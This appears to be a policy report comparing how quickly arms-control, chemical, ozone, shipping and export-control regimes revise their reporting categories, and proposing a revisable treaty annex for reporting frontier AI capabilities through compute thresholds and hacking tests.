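Some states gain from an outdated threshold. Shakirov (2019), in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days*, describes Western complaints that Russia held exercises close to the limit of 13,000 troops without inviting observers, and that it called others snap exercises. Russia was following the letter of the rules, so Western officials usually spoke of loopholes rather than violations. A state that benefits from a loophole has a good reason to block the revision that would close it, and it can, because every change to the Vienna Document needs the consent of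 all 57 participating states.

In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, von Arx (2012), the diplomat who coordinated the talks on the 2011 version of the Vienna Document, counts only five decisions on the document between 2000 and 2009, none of which modernised it. One reminded states to respect national holidays when planning inspections, which they had already promised to do. More than twenty proposals for real changes failed to win consensus. The chair of the negotiating forum issued six statements on points that nearly everyone supported, such as voluntarily announcing one large exercise a year below the notification threshold, but these did not have the status of decisions. From 2007, a dispute over a separate treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe also hampered the talks. Russia had suspended its part in that treaty, and some states refused to negotiate on the Vienna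 Document while the suspension lasted.

In May 2010 the participating states agreed on a better procedure, known as Vienna Document Plus, which let them adopt one change at a time. Each change would replace the old wording on the day they adopted it, unless they specified another date, and they would reissue the whole document at least every five years. Nine such decisions went into the version of November 2011, which took effect on 1 December. Most were small. One standardised how precisely states give a unit's coordinates, and another let them demonstrate a new weapon before formally deploying it.

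The next reissue was due in 2016, but states did not reach consensus. Russia would consider modernising the document only if NATO gave up what Russia called its policy of containment. In December 2018, ministers could not even adopt a decision that mentioned the need to modernise it. In 2019, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted a package of changes, which Russia rejected. States had to consider a new version every five years, but they could not adopt one if any state objected.

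### Fifteen years with the same biological forms

BWC parties decided on their exchange in 1986, and a group of experts designed the first forms in 1987. The head of the Convention's support unit told a United Nations (2025) meeting in Geneva that the present system is essentially the one parties agreed in 1991, when they increased the number of forms. In 2006 they changed how states submit and distribute the returns. In 2011 they deleted form D and made other changes that the support unit considers very minor, and they have changed nothing since.

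Adoption was quick once the parties agreed. The revised forms appear in an annex to the United Nations' *Final document of the 7th Review Conference* (2011). It was drafted in December, less than four months before the next returns were due. But the parties have changed the forms only at Review Conferences, which meet about every five years and decide by consensus. If a proposal fails at one conference, its supporters usually have to wait five years for the next.

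The 2022 Review Conference tried to speed things up by creating a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group had to decide by consensus and had fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026 to cover seven subjects, one of which was confidence-building and transparency.

Members had quite different ideas about the forms. Russia wanted a new one for military medical and biological work that a state carries out in other countries, and wanted form G to include plants that make vaccines for animals. Switzerland wanted to examine every form and perhaps add some. Ireland supported a review every five years, or sooner if there was a clear need. Iran opposed any new mechanism because it believed updates already happen automatically in practice, a view that is hard to reconcile with fourteen years without an update.

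Under the October 2025 text of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, parties would have started a review at their next conference, in 2027, and repeated it once in every five-year cycle. Even if everyone had accepted this immediately, no form would have changed before 2027.

Progress was slow at first. By the end of the group's December 2025 session, its members had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings. The parties' annual meeting opened three days later. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting closed on the first of its three planned days. In February 2026 the working group returned to the declarations but stalled over whether the text should list earlier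 proposals for changing them, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

A limited breakthrough came on 21 August 2026, when states agreed on a compromise Peru had drafted between proposals to change the forms and proposals for voluntary transparency measures. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States and Iran both asked for more time that morning. Australia did the same in the afternoon because its small delegation had not been able to attend all the parallel talks. It then sent word that it could accept the text, and the chair declared paragraph 13 agreed.

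That agreement is provisional. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no state is committed to any paragraph until all states accept the whole report. According to the chair in the United Nations transcript, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the close of the session. The rest included some of the hardest points, such as how far the new bodies should work by consensus. UNODA has scheduled the group's tenth and last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. After 55 of its 60 working days, the group had agreed on how to continue discussing the forms, which had not changed since 2011.

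Its chair has warned that if the 2027 conference only starts a further process, parties may have to wait until the 2032 conference, 21 years after the last change, to put the results into effect. The chair also mentioned recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, which nobody had in mind when drafting the forms in 1991.

### Adding Novichok to the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Novichok, the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, was not on the schedules at the time. Using it was still illegal, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But it was not covered by the strict rules that require states to declare even small laboratory quantities of the most dangerous chemicals.

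To amend the main text of the treaty, states have to hold a special conference and then ratify the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical and administrative changes to its annexes, including the schedules:

1. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal.
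3. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. It takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

If no state objects, this takes about 360 days. If a state objects, the decision passes to the yearly conference of all the parties, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.

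The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Council recommended it in January 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected, but changed its position after the others accepted a Russian proposal to list further chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals together on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

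The process took 600 days: 407 to reach a decision, 13 to send the formal notice and 180 for the change to take effect. Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months. Under the Vienna Document's rules, the objection could have blocked it entirely. The possibility of a vote probably made Russia more willing to bargain, since in June 2018 the same parties had outvoted it by 82 to 24 on giving the OPCW power to identify the users of chemical weapons.

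This relatively fast procedure had been available since 1997, yet Chemistry World notes that these were the first chemicals added to the schedules. Former Soviet scientists had described Novichok publicly in the 1990s, but in 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still thought they had too little information to comment on it. The procedure could not help until somebody proposed a change, which in this case happened only after an attempted murder.

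### Ozone and shipping

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties report every year how much of each they produce and trade. They can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". A party must propose it at least six months before the yearly meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party six months after the UN circulates it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

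In March 2007 several parties proposed an earlier phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly in refrigeration. The parties agreed in September to bring the main deadlines forward by ten years, and the change took effect on 14 May 2008, 14 months after the proposal.

But an adjustment changes how much of a chemical a country may use, while its reporting categories stay the same. To add a new group of chemicals, the parties need a formal amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. Proposals to add HFCs, the main replacements for HCFCs, began in 2009. The parties adopted the amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, more than nine years after the first proposals. For a reporting regime, this amendment is a more relevant case than an adjustment.

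Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object. Governments introduced this method after amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea failed to take effect. Those amendments needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and although few governments opposed them, most had not got round to the paperwork.

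A change to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, is a good example because it created a yearly report. In April 2016 the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization approved a draft rule requiring large ships to report their fuel consumption. The draft circulated for six months, and the committee adopted it on 28 October. Governments then had until 1 September 2017 to object. Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, would have blocked the rule. Objections did not reach either threshold, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2018, about 22 months after the committee approved the draft.

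The first reporting year was 2019, and shipowners had until the end of March 2020 to send in their figures, nearly four years after the committee approved the draft. Any new category in a yearly exchange has a similar lag, because states first have to collect a year's information.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly review

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the export controls of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe but not China. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Twice a year they tell one another about certain exports and refusals, so the lists also serve as reporting categories. Experts review the lists every year, and the members approve changes by consensus, normally in December. The decisions are not legally binding, and each government has to write them into its own rules.

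In December 2013 the members added tools for running "intrusion software", programs that get past a device's protections to extract data or take control. The European Union's controls took effect on 31 December 2014, nearly 13 months later. In the United States, a draft rule of May 2015 drew hundreds of comments, many from security researchers who feared it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders. The US government went back to the other members, which narrowed the wording in December 2017. The US controls took effect only in March 2022. The members had adopted a badly drawn category by consensus, and they took four yearly reviews to repair it.

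The yearly updates broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members agreed on few substantial additions, and Western officials mostly blame Russia for blocking the rest. Several governments then introduced the missing controls themselves, in similar wording, on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. Britain's controls took effect in April 2024 and the United States' in September. The American rules eased exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other countries a reason to adopt them. The European Union added such items to its common list in November 2025.

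This worked because the willing members make most of the equipment. An information exchange would gain less from the same approach. If most Vienna Document states had agreed, without Russia, to announce exercises of 5,000 troops, they would have learned more about one another but nothing new about Russia.

### What separates fast from slow

| Change | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to effect | Total |
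|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | 18 months from the decision to modernise | Days | About 18 months |
| BWC forms, current attempt | Nearly 4 years so far | None yet | At least 4 years |
| Chemical schedules, Novichok | 13 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, HCFC limits | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Montreal Protocol, HFCs added | 7 years | 2 years | Over 9 years |
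| MARPOL, fuel reports | 6 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Wassenaar, intrusion software | Confidential | 13 months in the EU, 8 years in the US | At least 13 months |

The Vienna Document's total time in the table is surprisingly short because changes to it need no ratification and can take effect on the day states adopt them. That total leaves out the decade of failed proposals before 2010 and the fifteen years since 2011. The participating states can make a change faster than the parties to any of the treaties, but only if all of them agree to it.

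The decision rule therefore matters most, though mainly when relations are bad. The Novichok and HCFC decisions both passed by consensus in the end, but governments knew that a vote was possible. Wassenaar's members managed for years with a strict consensus rule because they wanted broadly the same things.

Keeping technical annexes separate from the main text allows them to be changed without ratification, which helps the chemical and shipping treaties a great deal. The BWC's forms were never part of the treaty, so a need for ratification cannot explain why they are slow to change. The BWC's meeting schedule slows changes more. The chemical and ozone treaties have yearly meetings that can take decisions, while BWC parties have left changes to the forms to a conference every five years. One of the working group's unresolved disputes, over the powers of the annual meeting, is therefore more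 important than it sounds. There is a precedent for using that meeting, since the 2017 annual meeting adopted a work programme after the 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on one.

Any member of these regimes can propose a change, so the right to propose explains little of the difference in how quickly they change their reporting. It may matter more whether someone is responsible for noticing what is missing. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years with help from expert panels. BWC delegations have provisionally agreed that a new scientific review group would report to them every year, which could at least show them sooner that a form has become obsolete.

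Treating silence as consent lets a change go through when some governments have no objection but never reply. It does not help against a determined opponent if one objection is enough to stop the change. One objection is not enough by itself under the chemical treaty, where it leads to a conference that can vote, or in shipping, where a third of the parties must object. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has a postal procedure under which changes can take effect in little more than six months if nobody objects.

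Even the faster treaty procedures include waits totalling about 360 days for the chemical schedules, a year for ozone adjustments and 22 months for the fuel rule. Companies need some of that time to change equipment, and governments need some to change their laws. If an AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about elevenfold during the 14 months of the HCFC change and about thirtyfold during the 600 days of the Novichok one. A threshold for AI models that was sensible when a state proposed it could therefore be useless by the time it took effect.

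### Duties that no state accepted

Governments have a serious objection to easier revision. After a state agrees to report its vaccine plants, a majority or an ambitious secretariat could add items the state never agreed to report. New categories can also be aimed at particular countries, as Russia's proposed form on military biological work abroad is aimed mainly at the United States. Under majority voting, each bloc could try to write forms that embarrass the other.

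Treaties limit this danger in several ways. Some restrict what the fast procedure can change. SPREP's *Automatic adoption mechanism*, a text for a Pacific treaty on hazardous waste, confines annexes to "scientific, technical and administrative matters". This limit is useful but blurry, since listing Novichok was formally a technical change but was intensely political in 2018. The ozone treaty requires a double majority, which stops developing and developed countries from imposing changes on each other. Under the chemical treaty, the Director-General evaluates proposals but has no vote on them.

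Other treaties let a state opt out of a change. A CITES party can enter a reservation against a new listing. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, has a convention on seafarers' identity documents under which a state accepts an amendment unless it gives written notice otherwise. Opting out leaves gaps, probably where other governments most want information. But the gaps are visible, and a state that refuses one new category can keep reporting on all the others. Opt-outs may be the best protection available to a voluntary exchange, because a state that loses a vote can stop filing altogether.

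## Writing AI reporting categories that can be revised in months

States will not have to revise a reporting category as often if they choose the right measure. Most laws on frontier models use training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and lawyers seldom disagree about whether it exceeds a threshold. But a fixed threshold soon covers too many models, and it can miss some of the most capable ones.

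### The compute thresholds now in use

| Place | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the EU, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report at release and disclose critical incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a risk framework and send the state summaries of internal risks |
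| South Korea | More than 10^26, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks |
| China | About 10^26, in a framework from the standards committee TC260 | The model falls into a special tier for advanced systems |

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that the model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The official text of the rule, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, also lets the European Commission designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

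South Korea's extra conditions make a large difference. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists them alongside the compute threshold and describes a grace period of at least a year. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in the world met the criteria. Yet Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released eleven months earlier, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Either Korean officials doubted such estimates or the other two conditions excluded every model that met the compute threshold.

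### Why a fixed number goes out of date

The training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.6 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months and almost a hundredfold in three years. A compute threshold that only the largest models exceed when lawmakers set it will therefore cover many ordinary models a few years later.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected how much compute developers would use for training and how they would divide it between large and small models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method but counted only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones.

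| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimated | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI | | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning | 165, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 | 81, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 |
| Start of 2030, Epoch AI | | More than 200 |

Neither forecast includes models that developers never reveal.

Better training methods cause the opposite error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single capability scale and relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

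C = k log F + b

The constant k shows how much capability rises with compute among models trained by the same recipe. The term b rises as recipes improve. If a government wants its threshold to mark a fixed capability C*, it has to set the threshold F* so that

log F* = (C* − b)/k

As b rises, F* has to fall. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP somewhere between seven months and just over two years from now. If progress continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and compute thresholds would become useless.

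Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model did more computation each time someone used it. California's threshold includes fine-tuning but not this later computation. States could try to monitor it too, and Ansari found that 15 of 20 possible monitoring mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but none is adequate against a technically strong state that wants to hide what it is running.

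A government that raises the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable will miss more models that are cheap but capable. If it lowers the threshold to include them, it will also receive reports on hundreds of models that nobody is worried about.

### Revision powers that nobody has used

The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The AI Act requires the Commission to act "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or date for doing so.

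France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. In October its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), presented six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The EU amended other parts of the Act that year, but the official text still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission has the technical groundwork and the legal power to update it, so the delay is probably political.

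California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions. It accepted public comments for its first review until 1 June 2026. In August, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still listed no report as filed.

The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covered, but lawmakers removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *SB 1047*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's main definition by regulation every year.

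A government can revise a number quickly when it wants to and doesn't need anyone else's consent. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes how the United States set a fixed performance threshold for chip exports in 2022 and then progressively lowered it. In an information exchange, the participating states would have to agree on such changes, and some would prefer to report less.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also contains useful criteria for judging any new definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether it will apply to them, the answer should be easy to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on all three, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing it.

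### Four kinds of category and two models

States could have a technical body revise the compute threshold. They could instead define a category by a model's position relative to the frontier or by what it can do, or rely on a general duty to report significant change. Two test cases show how these four options would differ.

One model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its "large increase in capabilities". The other is a hypothetical model that a small company trains in early 2027 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the answers of larger models, and that is as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. Such a model is plausible because DeepSeek used roughly that much compute for the base model behind R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025.

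| Category | Mythos Preview | The cheap model | How to settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold that a technical body revises | Covered, if outside guesses are roughly right | Missed | Inspect the training records and the chips |
| The few most capable models | Covered | Covered only if the ranking uses test scores and few others have caught up | Compare results on an agreed index |
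| Ability to find and exploit software flaws unaided | Covered for exploiting, arguable for finding | Covered, if somebody tests it | Run a joint test on secret targets |
| A general duty to report significant change | Covered | Uncertain | Hold consultations, then ask a panel |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guesses that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP. If so, Mythos Preview exceeded every compute threshold now in use. But a declaration based on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have listed it with perhaps ten to thirty other models, with no reason to single it out. To cover the cheap model, the technical body would have had to lower the threshold more than 30-fold.

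An inspector could settle most disputes about compute with arithmetic. Suppose a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each chip could do 10^15 operations a second, and the company used 40% of that capacity. Training then took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The inspector could check the inputs against purchase records, electricity bills and the company's logs. Outsiders without these records often have to infer compute from a model's test scores, and Epoch AI's estimates of this kind are off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 but could not rule out that another 22 were also above it.

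A threshold set relative to the largest training run avoids the growth in the number of reported models. If states reported every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to be covered through 2028. In 2026 the rule would almost certainly have covered Mythos Preview, but it would not have covered the cheap model, whose developer used about 1/300 of the compute that Greenblatt guesses was used for Mythos.

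Ranking models by test scores would work better for the cheap model, but only until a dozen others could exploit flaws equally well. The cheap model would then drop out of the top group, even though it could do as much damage as before. A relative rule helps states judge a rival's progress by showing where the frontier is, but it does not show how many actors have a particular dangerous ability.

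A worldwide ranking is also partly circular, because China cannot know whether its best model is among the world's five most capable if the United States has not declared its internal ones. Each state could instead report its own three most capable models, which requires no information from abroad. The United States would then leave out some models that are better than any in most other countries, but the number would never need updating.

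A functional category describes the ability itself, so it applies to the cheap model too. But it fails California's first criterion because no developer knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. The small company might also never test for hacking ability, and then it would have nothing to report.

States would do better to put finding software flaws and exploiting them in separate categories. Mythos Preview's jump in ability was clearer for exploiting flaws than for finding them, so a category requiring both would have invited an argument. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched.

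To settle a dispute, testers from several countries could run the model against programs with unpublished flaws. They would have to switch off its safeguards and set limits on time, tools and computing power in advance, since a model with more attempts will succeed more often. Setting these limits would also account for much of the computation after training that compute thresholds ignore. A developer could still supply a deliberately weakened version of the model, so the testers would need to confirm that they had the version in use.

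Under a general duty, a state would report any change in AI capabilities that another government would reasonably consider significant. Mythos Preview would be easy to classify, because Anthropic withheld a profitable model on safety grounds and so evidently considered the change significant. The cheap model would be harder to classify, because its abilities would be nearly a year old by then and its government could say that nothing had changed at the frontier. Other governments might reply that the important change was the price, since many more groups could now afford to train such a model.

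None of the four is good enough alone. Ansari treats compute thresholds as a useful first filter, and states could use them to decide which models developers must test. They could add any model above a certain score on a general capability index, which would include the cheap model. The test would then determine what states report, and the general duty would cover abilities for which no test exists yet. GCSP describes a similar proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, which combines a band from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. However, a model would have to meet both conditions, so the proposal would miss the cheap model.

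### A worked example of an AI annex

A short treaty or political agreement could contain only the lasting duties. States would report on the models and capabilities listed in a technical annex, report other significant changes within 14 days, answer questions, and follow a fixed procedure for revising the annex. The agreement would limit the annex to what states report and how they measure it, so that nobody could use the annex to restrict what states may build.

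An entry in the annex might look like this:

- **What states report:** any released or internal model that takes control of at least half of the computers in a secret test network within 24 hours, without human help.
- **Which models developers test:** those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or scoring above a set level on a general index, every eight weeks and after major changes.
- **Expiry:** 18 months after the entry takes effect.
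- **Early review:** when any declared model takes control of a quarter of the computers.

A technical body would maintain the tests and propose changes. It might develop from an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 20 other countries have signed the initiative and that the EU supports it, while the United States resists international regulation. The body would need strict deadlines, because expert committees can be slow. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, complains that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years.

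A change would take effect unless a quarter of the states objected. The fastest timetable might be:

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The technical body drafts the change and tries it out | 30 | 30 |
| States can object | 45 | 75 |
| Ministries and developers prepare | 15 | 90 |

If reports are monthly and take 15 days to arrive, other governments would receive the first information under the new category 105 to 135 days after the process began. A capability that doubled every four months would have grown by a factor of about two in that time, compared with about thirty in the time the Novichok change took. If the capability doubled every two months, it would have grown by a factor of between three and five in those 105 to 135 days.

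If a quarter of the states objected, the change would go to a meeting within 60 days, which could adopt it by a two-thirds majority. It would then take effect after about 150 days in total. This procedure would help much less in an agreement between only the United States and China, because either could block any change. The deadlines would still force a country that opposed a change to reject it openly, which is harder than leaving a proposal unanswered.

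A revision can be finished in these 90 days only if a replacement test is ready. METR took about six months to publish measurements with longer tasks after warning that its old ones had become unreliable for the best models. If the technical body took six months to build a test from scratch, the whole revision would take about eight months. The body should therefore keep a harder version of every test in the annex in reserve.

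The review also has to start well before a test is solved. The odds of success, p/(1 − p) for a score of p, give a rough idea of how long before. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so the odds rose from about 0.01 to nearly 4, doubling about once a month. At that pace, a score of 50% would reach 90% in about three months, just as the new category took effect. The example uses 25% because the rise to 90% would then take about four and a half months, enough time for the first new reports to arrive as well.

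Scores on other tests have risen more slowly. The 2025 scores on Humanity's Last Exam imply that the odds of a correct answer doubled about every three and a half months, so a rise from 25% to 90% would take well over a year. Starting a review too early takes up some staff time, but a late review leaves governments with a category that no longer distinguishes between models.

Developers could help with the timing. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal under the EU's code of practice for companies to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest risk tier. If several developers expected to pass a test within six months, the technical body could start work before any score reached the trigger.

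The expiry date prevents old categories from piling up. An entry in this annex would lapse if nobody renewed it, whereas California's yearly review changes nothing if the Legislature ignores it. A state that disliked reporting might wait for entries to lapse. To prevent this, the technical body would propose a renewal or replacement three months before each expiry, and the proposal would pass unless a quarter of the states objected. Entries would last eighteen months, roughly the time in which the largest training runs grow tenfold, so a compute threshold would never fall more than about tenfold behind without a new decision.

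Even this procedure would have been too slow for Mythos Preview. If states had begun writing a hacking category the day Anthropic announced the model in April, the category would have taken effect in July, after Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. Under the general duty, the United States would have had to report the change within 14 days, without waiting for a new category.

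### Objections

Vague categories are easy to evade because an official who does not want to send a report can always decide that a change was not "significant". Carey (2025) makes a related criticism in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describing "systemic risk" in the EU's Act as a flexible but uncertain legal category. States could reduce the uncertainty by listing facts that create a presumption of significance, such as a developer withholding a model on safety grounds or a government restricting access to it. But a developer that wanted to avoid a report might then release a dangerous model anyway, or withhold it without giving the reason. Because companies can disguise their decisions in this way, the list should also include test results.

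Relative categories can reveal how states rank. If only the world's five most capable models qualified, a state whose model left the list would reveal that it had fallen behind. Companies would care too, since investors and customers follow such rankings closely. If each state instead reported its own three best models, changes to its list would not show how it compared with other countries, though the scores might unless states reported them in broad bands.

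The hardest objection is that states may refuse to let a technical body change their duties. California's lawmakers would not give even their own Attorney General that power. There is also a legal problem in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2006 that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. An American developer could therefore refuse to supply information under a new category until Congress or an agency required it, which might take years.

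Congress could pass a law in advance that let an agency collect whatever the annex listed, within set limits. The agency would adopt each change itself, so the United States would still make the final decision. Internationally, a state could opt out of a new version within the 45 days and continue to report under the old one, even past its expiry date.
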